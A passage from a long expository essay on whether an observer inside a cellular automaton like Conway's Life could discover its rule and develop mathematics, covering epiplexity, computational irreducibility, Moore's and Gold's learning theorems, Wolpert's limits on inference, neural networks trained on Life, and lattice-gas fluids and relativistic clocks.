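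This view plausibly explains how an observer would arrive at arithmetic and decide when to use it, but it explains less convincingly what makes mathematics true. Pythagoras's theorem follows from Euclid's axioms even though physical space is not exactly Euclidean, and no measurement of space could show that it doesn't follow. The empiricist can say that we learn from observation which axioms fit the world, but needs something else, such as logic, to establish what follows from them.

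Although nobody can observe infinitely many blocks, an infinite number system takes less work to use than a finite one, even on a finite part of the board. If the numbers had a limit, the observer would have to check at every step that its answer was still below it, whereas "divide the ticks by four" works for any number of ticks. This helps to explain why a bounded observer would adopt the whole numbers, and perhaps the real numbers. It gives much less reason to study the larger infinities of set theory, which don't obviously save the observer any work.

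### Wigner's puzzle

In 1960 Wigner called the effectiveness of mathematics in the natural sciences unreasonable. The puzzle is that physicists have often needed particular structures that mathematicians had already studied for their own sake. Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai, for example, published their non-Euclidean geometry around 1830, long before Einstein used curved geometry in his theory of gravity. A common reply is that mathematics is a language, and a sufficiently general language can describe anything. But that generality doesn't explain why mathematicians so often developed the right structures before physicists needed them.

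Empiricists have better replies. One is that mathematicians have described a huge number of structures, most of which have never matched anything physical, and people hear mainly about the ones that did. For example, there is a geometry for every whole number of dimensions, but physicists need only a few of them. Another is that Platonism doesn't explain the coincidence either. If mathematicians are describing a separate realm, we still have to ask why the physical world resembles it and how mathematicians know about it.

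The limits of observers suggest another reply. Mathematicians can study only structures simple enough to think about, and physicists can use only laws simple enough to calculate with. There are few short descriptions; for example, only 1,023 binary strings have fewer than ten digits. If both groups try the simple options first, they should often arrive at the same ones.

None of this explains why a world should have any regularities that a limited observer can use. Experiments with cellular automata suggest that a simple rule doesn't guarantee them.

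### What a limited learner can extract

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can find in data. They consider all programs that assign probabilities to possible data and run within a time limit *T*. For data *X*, the best program *P*\* is the one that minimises:

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

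The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the actual data, given the program's probabilities. The paper names the two parts of the minimum:

- The *epiplexity* of the data is |*P*\*|, the length of the best program. It measures structure.
- The *time-bounded entropy* is E[log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)]. It measures what still looks random to this observer.

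Fair coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a very short one that gives every sequence the same probability. A strictly alternating sequence has little of either. Data have high epiplexity when a long program predicts them better than any short one, by enough to justify its extra length. Epiplexity also adds a time limit that Dennett's test lacks, so a description counts only if the observer can use it within that limit.

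Limiting the observer's computing time also changes how much information a deterministic process can add. In classical information theory, applying a fixed function to data never increases their entropy. Similarly, the length of the shortest program that produces the data can grow by at most about the length of the function's program. By these standards, a Life board at tick one million contains hardly any information beyond the rule, the initial state and the number of ticks. But these measures assume an observer with unlimited time. Finzi and colleagues prove that a deterministic process can add information for a time-limited observer if it is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a long one that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. If the generator turns *k* bits into *n*, the ordinary entropy stays at *k*, but the time-bounded entropy rises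 to nearly *n*. Cryptographers believe such generators exist, although nobody has proved it.

That theorem shows that computation can create apparent randomness, which doesn't help an observer. The paper's proof about structure is much weaker. It shows, under a similar assumption, that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. The evidence that simple rules can produce rich structure comes mainly from experiments.

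These experiments used elementary cellular automata, in which each cell in a row updates according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. The researchers first ran rows of 64 cells for 1,000 steps from random starts to remove short-lived behaviour. They then trained neural networks of various sizes, with the same architecture as language models, to predict the row 48 steps later. They estimated epiplexity from the number of bits needed to encode the trained network.

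| Rule | Training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reached the best possible predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | Made no progress | Maximal | Close to zero |
| 54 | Kept improving with more computation | Medium | High |

Each of the three rules fits in eight bits, so the simplicity of a rule doesn't determine how much a limited learner can find in its results. An observer could live under a very simple law and find that mathematics helps it predict almost nothing. Wigner's puzzle therefore includes two questions, why the laws of our world are simple and why their consequences are partly predictable.

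Another experiment tested the effect of giving the learner more computing power. The networks had to predict rule 54 over 64 steps. Some gave the final row directly, while others wrote out 16 rows along the way, one for every four steps. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity at first rose as they grew. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step networks suddenly overtook them, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think that the successful networks had learned to apply the rule repeatedly, which takes a short program but a lot of computation. The direct networks did not have enough computing power for this and presumably relied on gliders and their collisions.

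This is the best experimental support for the view, because it shows a learner replacing higher-level knowledge with the rule once it has enough computing power. But epiplexity measures how much structure a network contains, not what the structure is, so the part about gliders is an inference. The researchers also regard the drop as unusual. They expect more computation to reveal more structure in natural data, since simulating the underlying physics would take far too much computation.

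Knowing the rule is also not enough when part of the state is hidden. In another experiment, the networks had to predict four steps of rule 30 on a row of 32 cells, with up to five of the initial cells missing. Their remaining error matched the number of missing bits, the best possible result, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with that number. The networks seemed to consider every possible combination of values for the missing cells and rule out those that conflicted with the cells of the final row as they appeared. The automaton itself never has to do this, but an observer inside Life nearly always does, because it sees only a little of its board.

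Finzi and colleagues use Life as their main illustration of emergence. A system is emergent by their definition if a faster and a slower observer need programs of about the same length to predict one tick, but the slower one needs a longer program to predict many ticks, and the difference in length grows without limit as the board gets bigger. They argue that Life should meet this definition because larger boards contain more kinds of objects worth knowing about. They have not proved this and expect a proof to be difficult, because small changes to the rule can destroy the objects.

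### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram makes a more sweeping claim in *Observer Theory*. He calls a process computationally irreducible if finding its outcome takes about as much computation as the process itself. He thinks that most complex systems are like this, but that they always contain pockets of reducibility, where shortcuts work. Observers depend on these pockets. A glider in empty space would be an example of such a pocket.

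For Wolfram, observing means treating many different states as equivalent. A piston registers the pressure of a gas by adding up many molecular impacts, and many different arrangements of molecules give the same reading. Counting the twelve blocks works the same way. Wolfram thinks the main laws of twentieth-century physics can be derived from the collection of all possible computations, given only that our computing power is limited and that we believe we persist through time.

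Blundell applies the idea to mathematics too. Mathematicians rarely work from the axioms, just as engineers rarely calculate the flow of water molecule by molecule. They reason about real numbers or surfaces without considering how to build these from simpler elements. Blundell quotes a similar remark by Wigner, that mathematics "would soon run out of interesting theorems" if it used only the concepts in its axioms. Limited observers therefore need higher-level concepts in mathematics as well as in physics.

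Part of this picture has been proved. Life can imitate any Turing machine without slowing it down too much, and complexity theorists have proved that some long computations cannot be done quickly by any method. It follows that no method can predict every finite Life pattern as quickly as division predicts a glider. More precisely, no method can determine whether a given cell will be live at tick *t*, for every finite pattern and every *t*, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the pattern and the number of digits in *t*.

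Wolfram claims that irreducibility is everywhere, which is much stronger than the theorem that any given shortcut fails on some patterns. He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, a conjecture that, roughly, nearly all processes that aren't obviously simple have equal computational power. Even for rule 30, the standard example of unpredictable behaviour, researchers believe but have not proved that running it backwards is hard. A guarantee that pockets of reducibility exist also doesn't mean that an observer can find them or that they matter to it. In the experiments with rule 30, the networks found none they could use.

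Wolfram points out a circularity in his own account. The material an observer is made of changes all the time, so the observer persists only if something treats its successive states as the same, and on his account that something is the observer. He says a further assumption is needed to break the circle, and suggests that the size of observers might help. Until someone makes that precise, his derivation of physics from the nature of observers remains a research programme. The more modest claim, that limited observers must look for shortcuts, doesn't depend on that derivation.

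### What the view concedes to its rivals

Someone who holds this view can accept the first step of *A Philosophical Tautology*, that the rule and the initial state fix everything on the board. With enough time and memory, an observer that knew both could work out the state of any cell at any tick without mentioning gliders. But mathematics can still be useful to an observer that knows the rule. Such an observer still has to learn how fast gliders travel and what their collisions produce, and it can use a theorem to learn things it could not otherwise find out in time. This is compatible with the post's argument, since the observer's copy of the theorem is itself a pattern of cells.

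The view fits less well with theorems that explain why something never happens. Even an observer with enormous computing power would need the counting proof to know that every automaton of a certain kind has orphans. A defender of the view can reply that any finite observer is limited, but must then accept that the proof isn't a shortcut for a calculation that a faster machine could do. That reply concedes a good deal to those who think that mathematical facts explain without causing.

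Tegmark's hypothesis is compatible with this view, since his "frog" is an observer with limited computing power inside a mathematical structure that his "bird" sees whole. But mathematical shortcuts would be just as useful to the frog if its world were the only one, so their success is no evidence that other structures exist.

The view also leaves open whether mathematical objects exist. Dennett compares a planet's centre of gravity with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. Both are abstract points with exact definitions, and he gives them the same metaphysical status. He thinks the centre of gravity deserves to be taken seriously because, unlike the lost sock center, it is useful to science. An observer can use usefulness to choose which abstract objects to think about, but a nominalist will say that the observer need not believe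 they exist. A platonist can answer that Dennett's own test relies on descriptions that perhaps nobody will ever write down, which raise the same difficulty for the nominalist as unwritten proofs.

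## Can an observer inside discover the rule of its world?

An observer can follow gliders and count blocks without knowing why they behave as they do. To discover the rule, it has to work out what single cells do from whatever reaches its sensors.

### Why nothing guarantees success

McCarthy wanted to study the question mathematically. *Models of Epistemological Systems* (1977) compares his plan with metamathematics, in which logicians study a whole system of axioms from outside instead of arguing about each axiom. We can likewise look at a Life board from outside and ask what a given program on it would find out.

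In *Message to AILIST on metaepistemology* (1988), a post to an AI mailing list, McCarthy argued that the basic structure of a world may be unknowable to those who live in it. Intelligent beings evolve in a world that nobody created for their scientific convenience, and no theorem guarantees that they can discover all its laws. What they can discover depends on how much of the world's structure happens to interact with them. McCarthy took Kant to hold that the "thing in itself" is unknowable in principle, but he himself claimed only that the world's structure might be unknowable.

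In one of his examples, a Life computer simulates a different cellular automaton, and this second-level world contains an observer, a computer whose sensors detect only second-level cells. What this observer detects would be the same whatever machine ran the simulation, so it can't be evidence for Life. The observer could discover the exact second-level rule and still know nothing about the machine running it. The example assumes that the simulation never goes wrong. If a stray glider damaged the machinery, the observer might see its laws fail and suspect that its world depended on something else, but it would have little reason to think of Life.

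In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), insect-like creatures evolve inside the Autoverse, a cellular automaton with its own chemistry. Visitors from outside tell them about the automaton and its designer, but the creatures reject this account in favour of their own theory, which needs no designer.

An observer could also fail because of its philosophy. If it believes that claims about undetectably small things are meaningless, it may never consider the hypothesis that its world consists of cells. McCarthy imagined Life physicists who take this hypothesis seriously, and Life philosophers of science who try to forbid it.

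These arguments show that the observer might fail to discover the rule, but not that it probably will. Its chances depend on what it can detect, how long it survives and which experiments it can do.

### Sensing and survival

An observer might use gliders as radar, like McKenzie's Ant-1, by firing one and waiting for something to come back. If the glider hits a block, the two may vanish or leave debris, depending on exactly how they meet. The observer has to infer what was there from the result, and by then the collision has usually changed or destroyed the object. To make that inference, it needs to know how gliders interact with different objects, which follows from the rule it is trying to discover, so it would have to catalogue collisions by trial and error, perhaps starting with objects it had placed itself.

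Radar is also less useful in Life than in our world, where radio waves travel much faster than the things they detect. No pattern can cross empty space in Life faster than half the speed of light, and some small, common spaceships reach that limit, moving two cells along a row every four ticks. A glider moves only one cell along the row in that time, so a glider signaling a spaceship's approach could arrive after the spaceship.

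An observer also has to survive, but eaters stop gliders only from certain directions. McCarthy proposed a shield that ideally could advance into random surroundings, though no shield could advance against everything, because it might meet another shield. He also considered a shield that fails slowly. If the observer can retreat and build new layers faster than debris breaks through the old ones, it survives as long as it has open space behind it. He didn't know whether that space could be empty or would need a specially prepared repeating pattern.

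By October 2021, hobbyists' experiments had made it look much more likely that a machine could clear away the settled remains of a random board, though they had not fully proved the technique. Such a machine would not be foolproof, but one hobbyist thought it might work more than 99 per cent of the time. These results cover only settled debris, which is easier to deal with than an active region, and they depend on designers who know the rule. Someone outside the board could build a cleaning machine into an observer, but an observer that had to invent one would already need to know a lot about its world's physics.

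McCarthy also saw that an observer confined to orderly boards might discover less. He wrote that "the physics may be hidden" if the conditions for survival are too strict. An observer kept away from dense, chaotic regions is safe, but it doesn't see how cells behave in them.

An observer may receive very little information about its world. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues, 2025) requires an observer to have a boundary, an internal state that responds to inputs, and actions that affect later inputs. A thermostat meets this definition. So would a Game of Life pattern that can detect only whether a glider has arrived, and it would have to infer everything else about its world from a string of ones and zeros.

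### How much data the rule requires

Suppose the observer overcomes these problems and can read every cell in a patch of the board at two consecutive ticks. *Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times* (2020) describes this case as trivial, because the observer can write down a look-up table that gives a cell's next state for each arrangement of the cell and its eight neighbours.

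There are 2⁹ = 512 such arrangements, or neighbourhoods, so the table has 512 entries and there are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible rules. If the samples are independent and all neighbourhoods are equally likely, we can calculate how many the observer needs on average. When *k* entries are still blank, the chance that the next sample fills one is *k*/512, so the average wait is 512/*k* samples. Adding up the waits gives:

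512 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/512) ≈ 3,490

This is not many. A random patch of 60 by 60 cells already contains 3,600 neighbourhoods, although they overlap and so aren't quite independent.

Suppose the observer also assumes that only the number of live neighbours matters, not their positions. The table then has 18 entries, nine for live cells and nine for dead ones. This eliminates nearly all the rules, leaving 2¹⁸ = 262,144, but the average number of samples needed falls only to about 1,070. The observer still has to wait for live and dead cells with either no live neighbours or eight, and each of these four cases turns up on average only once in 512 samples.

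A settled board is much less informative than a random one. Only about 3 per cent of its cells are live, and most of them belong to a few common objects. A glider crossing empty space fills in ten of the 18 entries:

| Cell | Numbers of live neighbours that occur | Numbers that never occur |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Dead | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8 |

Blocks and flipping rows of three add nothing to this. An observer that has seen only these three kinds of object therefore can't tell which of 2⁸ = 256 rules its world follows, even after watching them for a billion ticks.

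One of these rules is HighLife, which differs from Life only in that a dead cell with six live neighbours also comes alive. Blocks, flipping rows and gliders behave the same under both rules. But HighLife has a small pattern that copies itself, and Life has nothing comparable of that size. An observer could therefore predict everything around it correctly and still be wrong about which patterns are possible in its world.

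The ship, a less common still life, is a ring of six live cells around a dead one. The dead cell stays dead, so an observer that finds a ship can rule out HighLife. But an observer cannot learn from any still life what happens to a live cell with five or more live neighbours, because every live cell in a still life has two or three.

*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) reports the same problem in tests of neural networks on many different rules. Each network saw eight consecutive states of an 8-by-8 board and had to predict the next eight. The observed states contain 7 × 64 = 448 updates of single cells. In about a third of the cases, the correct continuation depended on an entry that those states had never revealed, so no method could have worked it out from them alone.

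Experiments can produce neighbourhoods that a settled board rarely contains. An observer that can arrange cells as it likes needs at most 512 experiments to learn the rule, or 18 if the rule depends only on a cell's own state and its number of live neighbours. An observer that can only fire gliders can still make them collide, which briefly creates crowded neighbourhoods.

The observer does not need to see the result of every update directly. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), researchers trained networks on one-dimensional automata and hid what certain neighbourhoods turned into at every step. A wrong guess about a hidden cell led to wrong predictions about visible cells two or more steps later, so the network still received indirect evidence. An observer inside Life could similarly use the debris from a collision to infer updates it did not see. But if a neighbourhood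 never occurs, there is no evidence of what it would turn into.

The task is harder if slow sensors show the observer only every second tick, because a cell's new state then depends on a 5 by 5 square of cells, which can have 2²⁵, or about 34 million, patterns. The observer doesn't need to see them all, since the two-tick table must come from applying one rule twice. But the observer can no longer read the rule directly from the data and has to search for one that fits. The 2020 paper on nonconsecutive observations describes a method for this search, which was first tested on two one-dimensional automata, rules 30 and 110.

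Even with a complete table, the observer knows only what has happened where it has looked. It has to assume that the same table applies everywhere and will keep applying, presumably because that is the simplest hypothesis that fits its observations.

### When a test destroys the evidence

In 1956 Edward Moore, who also proved the theorem about orphans, studied what can be learned about a machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. McCarthy regarded this work as the forerunner of his own. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* states one of Moore's theorems: there is a machine for which any two states can be told apart by some experiment, but no experiment can determine which state the machine started in.

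*Undecidability everywhere?* describes a machine that provides a short proof. The machine has three states and three buttons, both numbered 1 to 3. Pressing a button puts the machine into the state with that number. The machine outputs 1 if it was already in that state and 0 if it wasn't.

- Any two states are distinguishable. To tell state 1 from state 2, press button 1. The output is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.
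- Now suppose that the machine could have started in any of the three states and that you press button 1 first. If the output is 0, it started in state 2 or state 3. But it is now in state 1 either way, so nothing you do later can tell you which. The same goes for the other two buttons.

*Automata* explains that Moore's own machine, which has two inputs, works in much the same way. An observer who starts with one input can't tell states 1 and 2 apart, and one who starts with the other can't tell states 1 and 3 apart.

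Using a glider to test an unknown object in Life can have this effect, because different objects may leave the same debris. But the theorem applies only when there is a single machine to test. *Computational universes* points out that someone with many identical copies can use a fresh one for each experiment. A Life observer can often do this, since a board may contain millions of identical blocks. But the observer has only one copy of the whole board, and different initial states can lead to the same board, so it could discover the rule and still be unable to recover the initial state.

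Another of Moore's theorems, quoted in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012), does apply to the rule. For any machine and any set of experiments on it, other machines would have given the same results, even though some further experiment could tell them apart. According to the proof, a finite set of observations might reveal all of a machine's states or only some of the states of a larger machine. So experiments can show that a system has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more.

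For example, suppose that cells had a hidden clock and that each cell died after staying live for a billion ticks. An observer who had watched blocks for a million ticks would have no evidence of this. The theorem means that a Life observer could never prove that its world was exactly Life. This isn't an objection to ordinary science, which doesn't require proof that its models are complete.

### Finding the right answer without knowing it

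Even if the observer cannot prove what the rule is, it might eventually settle on the right one. E. Mark Gold formalized this idea in the 1960s as "identification in the limit". *Algorithmic Scientific Inference Within Our Computable Expected Reality* (Case, 2011) describes a learner that receives the values *f*(0), *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on of a function *f*, one at a time, and after each one outputs a program as its current theory. The learner identifies *f* if, from some point on, it always outputs the same program and that program computes *f*.

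Gold and, later, Lenore and Manuel Blum showed that a single learner can identify every function that a program can compute in polynomial time. The learner works through a list of hypotheses. Here is the same method for Life, where *f*(*t*) is the reading of a particular sensor at tick *t*:

1. List every combination of a rule that depends only on the number of live neighbours and a finite initial pattern. There are infinitely many, but one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
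2. For each combination, simulate the board to find out what the sensor should have read at each tick so far.
3. Guess the first combination on the list that matches all the readings.

Suppose the true combination is number 5,000. The learner will never go past it, because that combination's predictions are always correct. The learner drops each of the 4,999 earlier combinations for good if it ever makes a wrong prediction, so the learner changes its mind at most 4,999 times.

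The observer may still settle on the wrong rule. An earlier combination with a different rule might give the same readings forever, as HighLife would if no dead cell ever had six live neighbours. McCarthy's second-level observer would settle on the second-level rule, or on something that predicts the same readings. The method finds a correct way to predict the data, but it is guaranteed to find the true rule only if the data distinguish that rule from its rivals.

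The learner also never knows that it has finished. After a million correct predictions, its current guess could still fail at the next tick. Case points out that scientists also don't know when, if ever, they have reached a good theory.

The method also needs more and more memory as the record of readings grows, but an observer inside the world occupies a finite region and so has limited memory. And if live cells are scattered at random over an infinite board, no finite initial pattern matches the board, so the true combination of rule and initial pattern isn't on the list. The observer would then have to look for a rule that explains how each patch changes rather than try to explain the whole history.

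No learner can identify every computable function. An adversary can defeat any given learner by feeding it zeros until its current program predicts that the next value is 0, then giving it a 1. The learner must eventually reach such a program, because a sequence that ends in zeros for ever is computable and the learner would have to identify it. Repeating this procedure for ever forces the learner to keep changing its program, and the resulting sequence is computable because a program can carry out the whole procedure.

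Case also reports that learners can identify more kinds of function if they are allowed to propose theories that contradict the data they already have. This is because the theories are programs, which may run forever without giving an answer, so a learner can't always check whether a theory fits the data. This problem doesn't affect the method for Life, because every simulation of a finite pattern reaches tick *t* after a finite amount of work.

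### Wolpert's limits on devices that know things

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) asks what a device can know about the world that contains it, whatever the laws of that world are. Let *U* be the set of possible histories of the world. An inference device consists of two functions on *U*. The setup *X*(*u*) is how someone prepares the device in history *u*, including the question they ask it. The conclusion *Y*(*u*) is its answer, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history. Observing, predicting and remembering all fit this description.

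Let Γ be some feature of the world that can vary between histories, such as whether a given cell is live at tick 1,000. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup *x* such that in every history with *X*(*u*) = *x*:

*Y*(*u*) = 1 exactly when Γ(*u*) = γ

For any question of the form "Does Γ have this value?", there is a way to prepare the device that guarantees a correct answer.

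The first theorem is that every device fails to infer something, such as its own conclusion *Y*. To infer *Y*, the device would need a setup for the question "Is your answer no?" In every history with that setup, it would have to answer yes exactly when its answer was no, which is impossible.

The second theorem concerns two devices that people can set up independently, meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Such devices can't both infer each other's conclusions. Suppose that they could:

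- The first device has a setup that makes its answer always the same as the second's, so *Y*₁ = *Y*₂.
- The second device has a setup that makes its answer always the opposite of the first's, so *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁.
- Some history contains both setups. In that history *Y*₁ = −*Y*₁, which is impossible for a number that is 1 or −1.

On a Life board, this means that two independent observers can't both predict each other perfectly, however large and fast they are. The proof doesn't depend on the rule. It would also work in a finite world with no chaos, and for devices more powerful than any Turing machine. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert calls the proofs of these theorems "almost trivial" and says that their interest lies in what they imply. His definition of inference counts even accidentally correct answers, so the limits don't come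 from an unreasonably high standard of knowledge.

Wolpert's theorems limit what an observer can know about its own answers and those of other observers, but they don't stop it from discovering the rule of its world. If every history in *U* obeys Life's rule, the rule doesn't vary and there is nothing to infer. If *U* includes worlds with different rules, which rule holds is a feature like any other, and Wolpert proves that for any single feature, some device infers it. That device is only a pair of functions, so the proof doesn't show that anyone could build it out of cells, but the theorems don't rule that out either.

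### What neural networks have learned about Life

Neural networks can recover Life's rule from examples, although early attempts often failed. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) worked out by hand how a network with only 25 adjustable numbers could apply the rule perfectly. They then trained 64 networks of this design from random starting values, showing each a million boards. Only about 4.7 per cent learned the rule, even though all of them could represent it. With three times as many internal units, more than half learned it.

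Predicting several ticks at once was harder still. In the same study, networks predicting three or more ticks needed over 24 times the minimum number of units to learn reliably. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) reported that its minimal networks never learned to predict three or more ticks.

Later designs solved the one-tick problem. Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, trained a network of logic gates on all 512 neighbourhoods. It learned the rule perfectly and produced gliders and blocks correctly on a larger board. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, replaced the standard response of each unit with an adjustable quadratic curve, which suits Life better because a cell needs neither too few nor too many live neighbours. Their network learned the rule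 in all 128 training runs with only 29 adjustable numbers.

The same network failed every time when 95 per cent of the cells in its training boards started live. Overcrowding killed nearly every cell on the first tick and left most boards empty, so the training data contained almost no examples of birth or survival. An observer inside a world would have the same problem if it looked only where nothing informative happens.

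An observer in Life has to work out an unfamiliar rule, which is harder than learning one fixed rule. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) summarises two earlier systems. LifeGPT, trained on 10,000 boards, perfectly predicted the next state of 109 out of 110 new boards. AutomataGPT, trained on 100 different rules, was 98.5 per cent accurate when predicting one tick under rules it had not seen before.

Scores for single ticks can be misleading, because one wrong cell can spoil all the ticks that follow. Guo and Liu therefore counted a prediction as correct only if all 512 cells were right over eight ticks. They used rules that were new to the networks and, for this test, made sure that the eight observed states contained every entry needed. A standard network got 96.3 per cent of the cells right but only 18.9 per cent of the full predictions. The main difficulty was connecting each neighbourhood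 with what it became one tick later. After Guo and Liu changed the design to store the two together, a network with just 2,600 adjustable numbers got every prediction right.

They also tested what happens when an entry is missing, using only rules in which a live cell and a dead cell have opposite outcomes when each has three live neighbours, and also when each has four. A network that had learned this regularity from other rules could fill in a missing entry from its counterpart, and the best designs got 99.5 per cent of the full predictions right. Knowledge of other worlds can therefore make up for missing evidence about this one. But Life breaks the regularity, because a cell with three live neighbours is always live at the next tick and a cell with four never is. A network that relied on the regularity there would fill the gap with the wrong answer. An observer that has known only one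 board cannot learn such regularities from other worlds, or check whether its own world is an exception.

All these networks observe the grid from outside. *Carle's Game* (Davis, 2021) makes this point about learning programs that can switch cells on and off under any of the 262,144 rules that depend on the number of live neighbours: they "interact with a CA universe, but they are not of it". Such a program can create any neighbourhood, and no glider can damage it. Even the networks that only observe receive the complete grid, already divided into cells and ticks. An observer made of cells would have to discover that cells and ticks exist before it could start to fill in a rule table.

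## Would the observer's mathematics resemble the rule?

An observer that never finds out about cells can still build a successful physics, and the mathematics of that physics may have little in common with the rule. Life's rule needs only two states and counting to eight. Physicists have worked out that inhabitants of some other automata would find mathematics that includes the equations of fluid flow and the coordinates of relativity.

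### A fluid made of bits

A lattice gas is an automaton whose particles hop between the sites of a grid and collide when they meet. Boghosian, in *Lattice Gases and Cellular Automata*, describes one that Hardy, de Pazzis and Pomeau devised in the 1970s on a square grid. A site can hold at most one particle for each of the four directions, so four bits describe it. Each tick has two stages:

- *Collision.* If a site contains exactly two particles and they meet head-on, they leave at right angles to their old path. Otherwise every particle keeps its direction.
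- *Streaming.* Every particle moves to the next site in its direction.

Collisions never change the number of particles or their total momentum. Let *n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃ and *n*₄ be 1 or 0 according to whether a site has a particle moving right, up, left or down. After a collision, the bit for "right" is:

*n*₁ − *n*₁(1 − *n*₂)*n*₃(1 − *n*₄) + (1 − *n*₁)*n*₂(1 − *n*₃)*n*₄

The middle term removes a right-moving particle when it meets a left-moving one, and the last term adds a right-moving particle when an upward-moving and a downward-moving particle collide.

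We get from bits to a fluid by imagining many copies of the grid with different initial states. Let *N*₁ be the fraction of copies that have a right-moving particle at a given site and tick. We want an equation for the *N*s alone, but the average of a product is not usually the product of the averages. If right-moving and left-moving particles are each present half the time, they could be present together anywhere from never to half the time. We would need another equation for how often pairs occur, which would involve larger groups, whose equations would involve still larger ones, without end.

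Physicists stop this regress by assuming that particles about to collide are uncorrelated, as Ludwig Boltzmann did for real gases. We can then replace each *n* in the formula with the corresponding *N*, which can be any number between 0 and 1. A standard calculation turns the result into equations for density and average velocity over distances much larger than the grid spacing. Boghosian warns that the assumption of uncorrelated particles is unlikely to be strictly true, especially in dense gases.

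The square grid gives the wrong equations. The drag on an obstacle depends on how someone turns it relative to the grid, whereas a real fluid has no preferred directions. The reason is that the fluid's internal friction depends on sums in which each particle's velocity appears four times. We can check such a sum by choosing a direction, measuring how far one step along each grid line advances in that direction, raising each distance to the fourth power and adding them up:

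| Angle to a grid line | Four neighbours | Six neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 2.25 |
| 15° | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 30° | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 45° | 1 | 2.25 |

With squares instead of fourth powers, the square grid would also give the same total at every angle. With fourth powers, the total changes with the angle on the square grid but not with six evenly spaced neighbours.

In 1986 Uriel Frisch, Brosl Hasslacher and Yves Pomeau used this fact to build a lattice gas that behaves like a real fluid, and Stephen Wolfram found the same solution at the same time. *Role of the H theorem in lattice Boltzmann hydrodynamic simulations* explains that six bits describe each site, one for each direction. The model also needs a collision in which three particles meet symmetrically. If there were only head-on collisions, each would remove one particle from each direction along one line and add one to each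 direction along another. The difference between the numbers of particles moving in the two directions would then stay fixed along all three lines, giving the model one more conserved quantity than a two-dimensional fluid has.

For a fluid that is hard to compress, the averaged equation is:

∂**u**/∂*t* + *g* **u**·∇**u** = −∇*P* + *ν*∇²**u**

Here **u** is the velocity, *P* the pressure (divided by the density) and *ν* the viscosity. This is the Navier–Stokes equation for real fluids, except that *g* equals 1 in a real fluid and depends on the density in the lattice gas. A small eddy in a steady current therefore drifts at *g* times the speed of the current instead of moving along with it. An observer who compared the two speeds could discover that its world has a preferred state of rest, that of the grid. Designers can remove the discrepancy by adding particles with other speeds. The same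 three physicists, with Rivet and others, later derived the fluid equations systematically from the exact equations for the bits, given a sufficiently symmetrical grid and suitable limits.

The mathematics of this fluid differs in kind from that of its substrate. A region of 100 by 100 sites contains 60,000 bits, so its density can take only 60,001 values. If the region is half full and the bits are independent, random variation changes the density by about 0.4 per cent. An observer who sees only such averages would reasonably treat density as a real number that varies smoothly and use calculus to predict it. Calculus is only an approximation, because a small enough region contains no smooth flow.

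The observer can also infer very little about the grid from the equation. Changing the collision rule usually changes only the viscosity, and water obeys the same equation although its molecules don't move on a grid. The grid can even have more dimensions than the fluid. No regular three-dimensional grid has the symmetry that the model needs, so researchers simulate three-dimensional fluids on a four-dimensional grid that does, with 24 neighbours for each site, and ignore the fourth coordinate.

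Life has no direct counterpart to this, because its rule doesn't conserve live cells, but a Life computer could simulate a lattice gas. The initial state matters too. In the discussion of *A Philosophical Tautology*, one commenter argued that a random board would already be as disordered as possible, so mathematics would not help any minds on it. That is roughly right for a lattice gas, which would start in equilibrium and never flow, but wrong for Life, whose rule turns a random board into sparse debris made up mostly of a few common objects.

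### Clocks and signals on a row of cells

An automaton's speed limit suggests another kind of physics. In *Time generated by intrinsic observers*, Svozil (1996) built clocks in a one-dimensional automaton from two mirrors and a "ray", a signal that moves one cell per tick. The ray bounces between the mirrors, and a digit beside them goes up by one after each round trip.

Inhabitants who can't see the board's ticks need a way to set distant clocks to the same time. Svozil has them use Einstein's method. Clock A sends a ray to clock B, which reflects it. The clocks are synchronised if B's reading when the ray arrives is halfway between A's readings when it leaves and returns.

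Now suppose that A and B are 8 cells apart and both move right by one cell every three ticks. B moves away from the ray on the way out, so the ray takes 12 ticks to reach it. A moves towards the ray on the way back, so the return takes 6. The observers riding with the clocks consider themselves at rest and assume that both trips took equally long. They therefore set B to show, at tick 12, what A showed at tick 9, and so treat two events three ticks apart on the board as simultaneous.

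Working this out for any speed *v* gives lines of simultaneity that tilt exactly as in special relativity. If *x* and *t* are the board's own coordinates, and the speed of a ray is 1, the moving observers' coordinates are:

*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*)/√(1 − *v*²)  and  *x*′ = (*x* − *vt*)/√(1 − *v*²)

In the example, A is at cell 3 at tick 9 and B is at cell 12 at tick 12. In both cases *t* − *vx* is 8, so both events have the same *t*′.

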